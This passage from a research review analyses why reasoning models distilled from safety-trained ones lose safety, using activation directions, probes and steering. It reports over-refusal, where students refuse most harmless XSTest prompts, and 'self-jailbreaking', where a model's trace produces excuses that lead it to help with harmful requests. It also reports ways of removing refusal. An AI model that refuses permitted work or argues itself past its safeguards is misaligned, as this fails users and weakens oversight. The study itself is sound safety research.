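Those 100 examples come from XSTest, so the student was trained on questions very similar to the 150 in the over-refusal test. This also biases a comparison with earlier models. Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal of 34.0% for the published 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model, 36.0% for RealSafe-R1 and 6.7% for their own model, but only theirs was trained on XSTest questions.

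Wang and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's students on STAR-1 together with up to 915 of the harmless rewritten requests. The share of XSTest prompts that the students didn't over-refuse, counting partial refusals as half, rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the reasoning score went from 56.3% to 57.2%. The benefit was smaller than Zhang and colleagues got from 100 harmless examples, presumably because Wang and colleagues' examples didn't come from the test set. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much harmless examples help with unfamiliar kinds of requests.

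Larger student models refused fewer harmless questions. The 32-billion-parameter versions of STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 refused 12.4% and 16.0% of them, less than half as many as the smaller versions did.

### Judgement or a habit of refusing

Xie and colleagues ran XSTest on the students trained on ten examples, and the results change how to interpret the ten-example finding. After training on ten STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B accepted 30.2% of the harmless prompts, down from 100%.

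A student with good judgement refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. A rough measure of this judgement is the percentage of harmful requests the student answers safely minus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses. A student with perfect judgement scores 100, and one that refuses every request or none scores zero.

| Safety training of s1.1-7B | StrongREJECT, safe answers | XSTest, wrongly refused | Difference |
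|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 38.0 |
| DirectRefusal, 10 | 87.9% | 48.2% | 39.7 |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 99.7% | 50.2% | 49.5 |
| STAR-1, 10 | 98.1% | 69.8% | 28.3 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 99.7% | 50.8% | 48.9 |
| R1-ACT, 10 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| R1-ACT, 959 | 98.1% | 18.8% | 79.3 |

By this measure, ten examples didn't improve the student's judgement. The difference barely changed with DirectRefusal and got worse with the other two sets. The student had mostly become more likely to refuse, whatever the request.

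The measure is harsh because XSTest prompts are designed to look dangerous. A student that refuses them might still accept an ordinary request for a recipe. The measure also combines two tests of different difficulty. But the low mathematics scores suggest that refusals may have spread beyond dangerous-looking prompts, at least in the students trained on 1,000 direct refusals. Testing the ten-example students on a few hundred everyday questions would show how often they refuse ordinary requests.

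The full R1-ACT set did much better than the other two, and only it contains harmless requests. Xie and colleagues conclude that the ten harmful examples teach the student to associate the trace format with refusing, while the full set teaches it to assess the request first. The full set is also almost a hundred times larger, so a run with five harmful and five harmless examples would test that idea better.

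Lee and colleagues' results show the same thing in a student model from another family. After training on direct refusals, Qwen3-0.6B answered 88.2% of StrongREJECT requests safely, but it also refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Testing it only on harmful requests would make the training look successful. The difference between the two rates was less than 5 points, compared with 28 for the untrained model.

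This weakens one argument for suppression. If a few examples simply restored the student's use of what it already knew about harm, they should also restore its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The Qwen chat model presumably had that ability to a fair degree, although Xie and colleagues don't report its XSTest score. Instead, ten harmful examples seem to have taught the students a new, cruder rule. The knowledge may well have survived, but these students don't seem to be using it. Yong and Bach didn't measure over-refusal in their 50-example student, so we don't know whether the same is true after joint mixing.

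### The trade-off explanation

The narrow version of the trade-off explanation, that restoring safety after distillation damages reasoning, is true of some recipes. Full fine-tuning on a thousand identical refusals at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ seriously damages reasoning, and the losses in both s1.1 students are far larger than chance would explain.

The broad version of the claim holds only if every method of restoring safety reduces reasoning accuracy, and the loss varies too much between methods to support that. DirectRefusal left s1.1-7B with an average safety rate of 99.5% and reasoning accuracy of 18.5%, while its rewritten version left the model with 96.3% and 48.7%. The 3-point difference in safety can hardly explain the 30-point difference in accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe nearly eliminated harmful answers on StrongREJECT while accuracy rose by almost 3 points.

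Training on safety examples can also make both safety and reasoning worse. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B scored 8 points lower on GPQA, which is within the margin of error, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Lee and colleagues found a clearer case in Qwen3-1.7B. Training on SafeChain lowered its reasoning average from 64.9% to 60.9% and raised its share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 36.1% to 57.5%.

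A smaller loss may still be unavoidable. Most of these tests would miss a loss of two or three points, and the students with no measured loss are often the ones whose behaviour changed least. Comparing MMLU-Pro scores across equally safe students, trained from the same starting model at several learning rates, could show whether any loss remains.

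## Measurements inside the models

A student model that helps with a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and helped anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, so several groups have examined the activity inside the network.

### Directions, projections and steering

For each token, every layer of a language model computes an activation, a list of numbers *h* (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B). To find a direction for a behaviour such as refusal, researchers average the activations from cases where the model refuses, average those from cases where it complies, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, *v*, is an arrow that points from compliance towards refusal. Researchers can then project a new activation onto the arrow or steer the model along it:

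$$\text{projection} = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The projection measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Steering moves the activation along the direction by an amount set by *α* while the model writes. This tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Many studies also use linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activation to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful.

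### Recognising harm

Yong and Bach added a question to each StrongREJECT request, asking whether the request was safe or unsafe. Reasoning models from three families, including s1.1, labelled 95–99% of the requests unsafe. But every request in StrongREJECT is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

Tests that include harmless requests give a similar result. In and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models could distinguish harmful from harmless requests. After Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on reasoning traces, a probe could still separate the two with an accuracy of about 0.98. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were also separable in Qwen3-4B, whether or not the model was writing a trace.

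The knowledge of what is harmful evidently survives distillation, which counts against the simple version of the forgetting explanation. But that knowledge may not come from safety training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on the four base models that DeepSeek used for its students with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These base models had no refusal training, yet the probes separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones much better than a classifier given only the text.

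Tsatsos then applied the same probes, unchanged, to DeepSeek's students. The probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. Distillation had barely affected how well the probes could detect harm. But the base models could already represent harm, so a student could lose everything it had learned about refusing and still pass a test of recognising harm.

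The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in another set, OR-Bench. They partly detect alarming language, so even a high score on such a test doesn't establish good judgement.

### Readiness to comply

To measure willingness to comply separately from recognition of harm, Yong and Bach gave the Qwen chat model 100 XSTest questions under five pairs of instructions, one in each pair to help with everything and the other to decline everything. They kept the responses that followed the instruction and took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a compliance direction. They derived a second direction, for perceived harm, from instructions to judge every request harmful or every request harmless.

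The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, greatest in the late layers.

Yong and Bach projected activations from the last token of each StrongREJECT request onto the compliance direction. Distillation raised the resulting score, mainly in later layers. They describe the score as highly negative in the chat model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B, but the axis of their chart seems to run from −40 to 0, so the student's score may not be positive. The score is measured before the student writes any of its trace, so excuses in the trace can't have caused the rise.

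A small part of the rise could be an artefact, because the compliance direction comes from the chat model. Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° when developers turned base models into distilled students or chat models. If the compliance direction rotated by 35°, that alone would shrink projections onto the old direction by about 18%. But s1.1 had far less training than DeepSeek's students, so its direction probably rotated less.

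The level of perceived harm is harder to interpret. Before the trace begins, the scores are negative if Yong and Bach compute the direction from response tokens and highly positive if they compute it from prompt tokens. Changes within a trace are more reliable, because both sets of scores drop at similar excuses in the one trace they show in full.

They measured those changes in 102 hand-annotated examples of self-jailbreaking. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they had the student regenerate it until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. The earlier part of the trace stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the new sentence.

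| Next sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Perceived harm drops after every kind of excuse studied. It drops most, by 4.1, after assumptions that the user has good intentions, and least, by 1.9, after speculation about legal exceptions. Some drop is unsurprising, because an activation computed just after "maybe the user is just curious" should reflect what that sentence means. It needn't mean that the student's assessment of the request has changed.

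Yong and Bach connected the excuses more directly to harmful answers by appending s1.1's excuses to harmful requests. The original Qwen chat model then complied more often, as did chat models from other families. Excuses can therefore weaken refusal in a model that never went through reasoning distillation, but after distillation the student produces them itself.

Steering also restored refusals. After an excuse, about 90% of s1.1's answers scored 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, meaning that they outlined how to carry out the request. Steering the activations towards greater perceived harm made s1.1 refuse more often, and stronger steering increased refusals further. Steering them away from compliance had a similar effect. Steering didn't change the parameters, so s1.1 could still refuse when its activations were shifted in these ways.

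This is stronger evidence for suppression than similar results from most of DeepSeek's students, since s1.1 started from a chat model with safety training. But all 102 examples come from harmful requests, and strong enough steering might make the student refuse harmless ones too, such as a request for a recipe. In that case, steering would have restored refusal but not the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

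### What fifty safety examples change

Mixing 50 STAR-1 examples into the distillation set lowered the attack success rate to 4.9%, but the student's reasoning still contained justifications for complying with harmful requests. Yong and Bach found this self-jailbreaking in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers, which is about 110 of 298 if they counted on StrongREJECT. The student also had a lower compliance score than s1.1, and Yong and Bach conclude that becoming less compliant made it more robust to its own justifications.

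For instance, when asked how to write a virus that infects a computer during startup, the student considers that the user might be curious or in an educational setting, then decides it is better to refuse. The safety examples seem to have changed the student's readiness to comply more than its tendency to think of excuses. This helps explain why so few examples are enough, since they don't have to teach the student to answer every excuse it might produce.

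The student's reasoning did change, however. In the virus example, it starts by recalling that the policies prohibit help with malicious software, much as a STAR-1 trace would. Careful reasoning can also include considering an innocent reading and rejecting it, so some of the 37% may not be failed attempts at self-jailbreaking. There is no matching figure for s1.1, because Yong and Bach count its excuses among harmful answers, so the examples could have made excuses much rarer without eliminating them.

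The lower compliance score doesn't distinguish suppression from coverage either, because it is consistent with both. Yong and Bach say self-jailbreaking explains only some of the failures, which is consistent with the rise in compliance before the trace begins.

### A drop in the refusal score

Yin and colleagues select safety examples using a late drop in the predicted chance of refusal, and this drop is also evidence about suppression. They made the predictions with a probe trained on last-layer activations from 256 examples. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal was at first about as high as in well-aligned ones, then dropped at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning.

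The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary answers from UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations. It might therefore have learned to detect harmful topics rather than refusal, and its high score during the trace might reflect only the topic of the request. The final drop is harder to explain that way, because the topic doesn't change in the last few tokens and well-aligned models such as Qwen3's thinking versions show little or no drop.

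Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they switched off the 3% of heads that lowered the refusal score most, the attack success rate fell below 10%. Before that, the rate for DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter students was 19% to 38%, depending on the test. The fall suggests that these heads help cause the harmful answers. But Yin and colleagues caution that switching off heads can damage other abilities, and switching off too many can make the output collapse.

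It is less clear that the end of the trace determines whether the student refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cut off traces from DeepSeek's Llama-8B after each sentence and had the student complete each shortened trace ten times. The paper used 32 requests that the student refused or answered depending on its trace. For these requests, the first few sentences largely determined whether the student refused.

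Sometimes the first sentence of the trace was enough to determine whether the student complied. On a request for instructions on committing identity theft, the student's compliance score averaged 0.98 out of 1 over 15 attempts when the trace began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The score was 0.00 when the trace began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". With the same openings, DeepSeek's Qwen-7B scored 1.00 and 0.13.

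So the opening of the trace may already make the outcome likely, and the drop that Yin and colleagues found may be where their probe can first detect it. That would also fit the eight-token SAFEPATH repair, which changes only how the trace begins.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1. The late drop in their refusal scores could come from incompletely imitating a teacher that sometimes refuses. It can't come from suppressing an earlier chat model's habit of refusing, because neither student had refusal training before distillation.

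In the same study, removing the refusal direction from the activations made all four reasoning models tested more compliant, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. Refusal is apparently harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models, which is a reason to be careful with refusal directions in them.

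### Opposed directions and shared neurons

Zhu and colleagues looked for a conflict between reasoning and safety by comparing the safety direction behind their training penalty with a reasoning direction computed from correct and incorrect solutions. In most layers of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the two were slightly opposed, with an average cosine of about −0.13. They interpret this as a small but systematic conflict.

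The correct solutions were reference answers, though, while the model wrote the incorrect ones. The reasoning direction may therefore separate reference texts from the model's writing, as well as good reasoning from bad.

The penalty itself is a more direct test. It grows with the square of how far training moves the activation at each layer *ℓ* along the safety direction *Ŝ*:

$$d_\ell = (h_{trained,\ell} - h_{original,\ell})\cdot \hat{S}_\ell, \qquad L_{total} = L + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_\ell^2$$

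*M* is the set of layers that they penalised, and *γ* was 0.5.

| Model and test | Chat model | Reasoning training | Reasoning training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 3B, GPQA | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B, harmful answers | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 7B, GPQA | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

Preventing movement along one direction prevented the loss of safety in both models. This suggests that the movement contributes to the loss, at least in these two. The changes in GPQA scores could be due to chance.

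Reasoning training moved the 7-billion-parameter model's activations consistently away from refusal, by 7.08 on average. In the smaller model, the movements in different layers nearly cancelled out, although its harmful answers also doubled. Penalising the movement in seven of the smaller model's layers didn't help, because it persisted in later layers, and Zhu and colleagues had to penalise 14. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model also wrote long traces less often, so it may have stayed safe partly by learning less of its teacher's behaviour.

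Before reasoning training, a second probe could predict from the activations whether the model would refuse. Afterward, it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the student recognises harm but no longer acts on it. That overstates the failure, since about three quarters of the 7-billion-parameter student's answers were still not harmful. The decision may instead have moved into the trace, where a probe applied only to the request can't detect it. Consistent with this, Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's signals for refusal and compliance were distinct when the model skipped its trace but overlapped within the trace when it wrote one.

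Yan and colleagues also make the strongest case for a trade-off at the level of individual neurons. They identified neurons that matter for safety and found that training on mathematics changed them more than it changed control neurons. Models in which the same neurons became better at mathematics and worse at safety showed more forgetting.

Their training experiments, however, suggest that the loss depends on the style of the traces. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems in two ways, adding or removing shortcuts such as confirming a first guess without checking it. All eight models gave more harmful answers after training on solutions with the shortcuts. After training on solutions without them, five of the eight gave fewer harmful answers than before training. If mathematical training necessarily competed with safety, removing shortcuts shouldn't have reversed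 the effect in those five models.

These results also count against the coverage explanation. Neither version of the mathematics data included refusals, so the lack of refusals can't explain why they had different effects. In another control, Yan and colleagues kept the mathematics questions but had the models copy text from them. The rate of harmful answers fell by 0.05 points, whereas it rose by 5.27 points with the reasoning data. However, copying is easy, so it may have changed the models too little to test coverage properly. The mathematics solutions are also much shorter than s1.1's traces.

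### Old behaviour after safety training

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied the reverse case, in which safety training fails to remove an older tendency to comply. They trained six chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning from seven teacher models. The prompts came from STAR-41K, the pool from which STAR-1 was drawn, so they used hundreds of times more examples than Yong and Bach's 50.

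The students still gave some harmful answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each request, many requests that had produced a harmful answer got safe answers more than half the time. The trained and original models' activations at the last token of the reply were also more similar for harmful replies than for safe ones.

They used this to pick, from the eight replies, the one whose activation differed most from the original model's. Compared with taking a single reply, this reduced the attack success rate by 35.4% on StrongREJECT and 31.3% on WildJailbreak. Choosing at random made almost no difference. After an additional stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 48.0% and 35.3%.

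Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the harmful replies to behaviour left over from the original model. But safety training mainly teaches a student to write policy reasoning and refusals, so a reply that looks unlike the original model's may just be a refusal. Choosing such replies also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A test on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the method selects for good judgement or just for refusal.

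If their interpretation is right, tens of thousands of safety examples can leave a model's earlier tendency to comply partly intact, and a thousand mathematics examples might leave an earlier tendency to refuse intact. The parallel is only suggestive, because these students trained on safety examples rather than mathematics, and only with LoRA. The measurements of compliance in students that did lose safety come mostly from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues didn't reproduce the loss at 14 billion.
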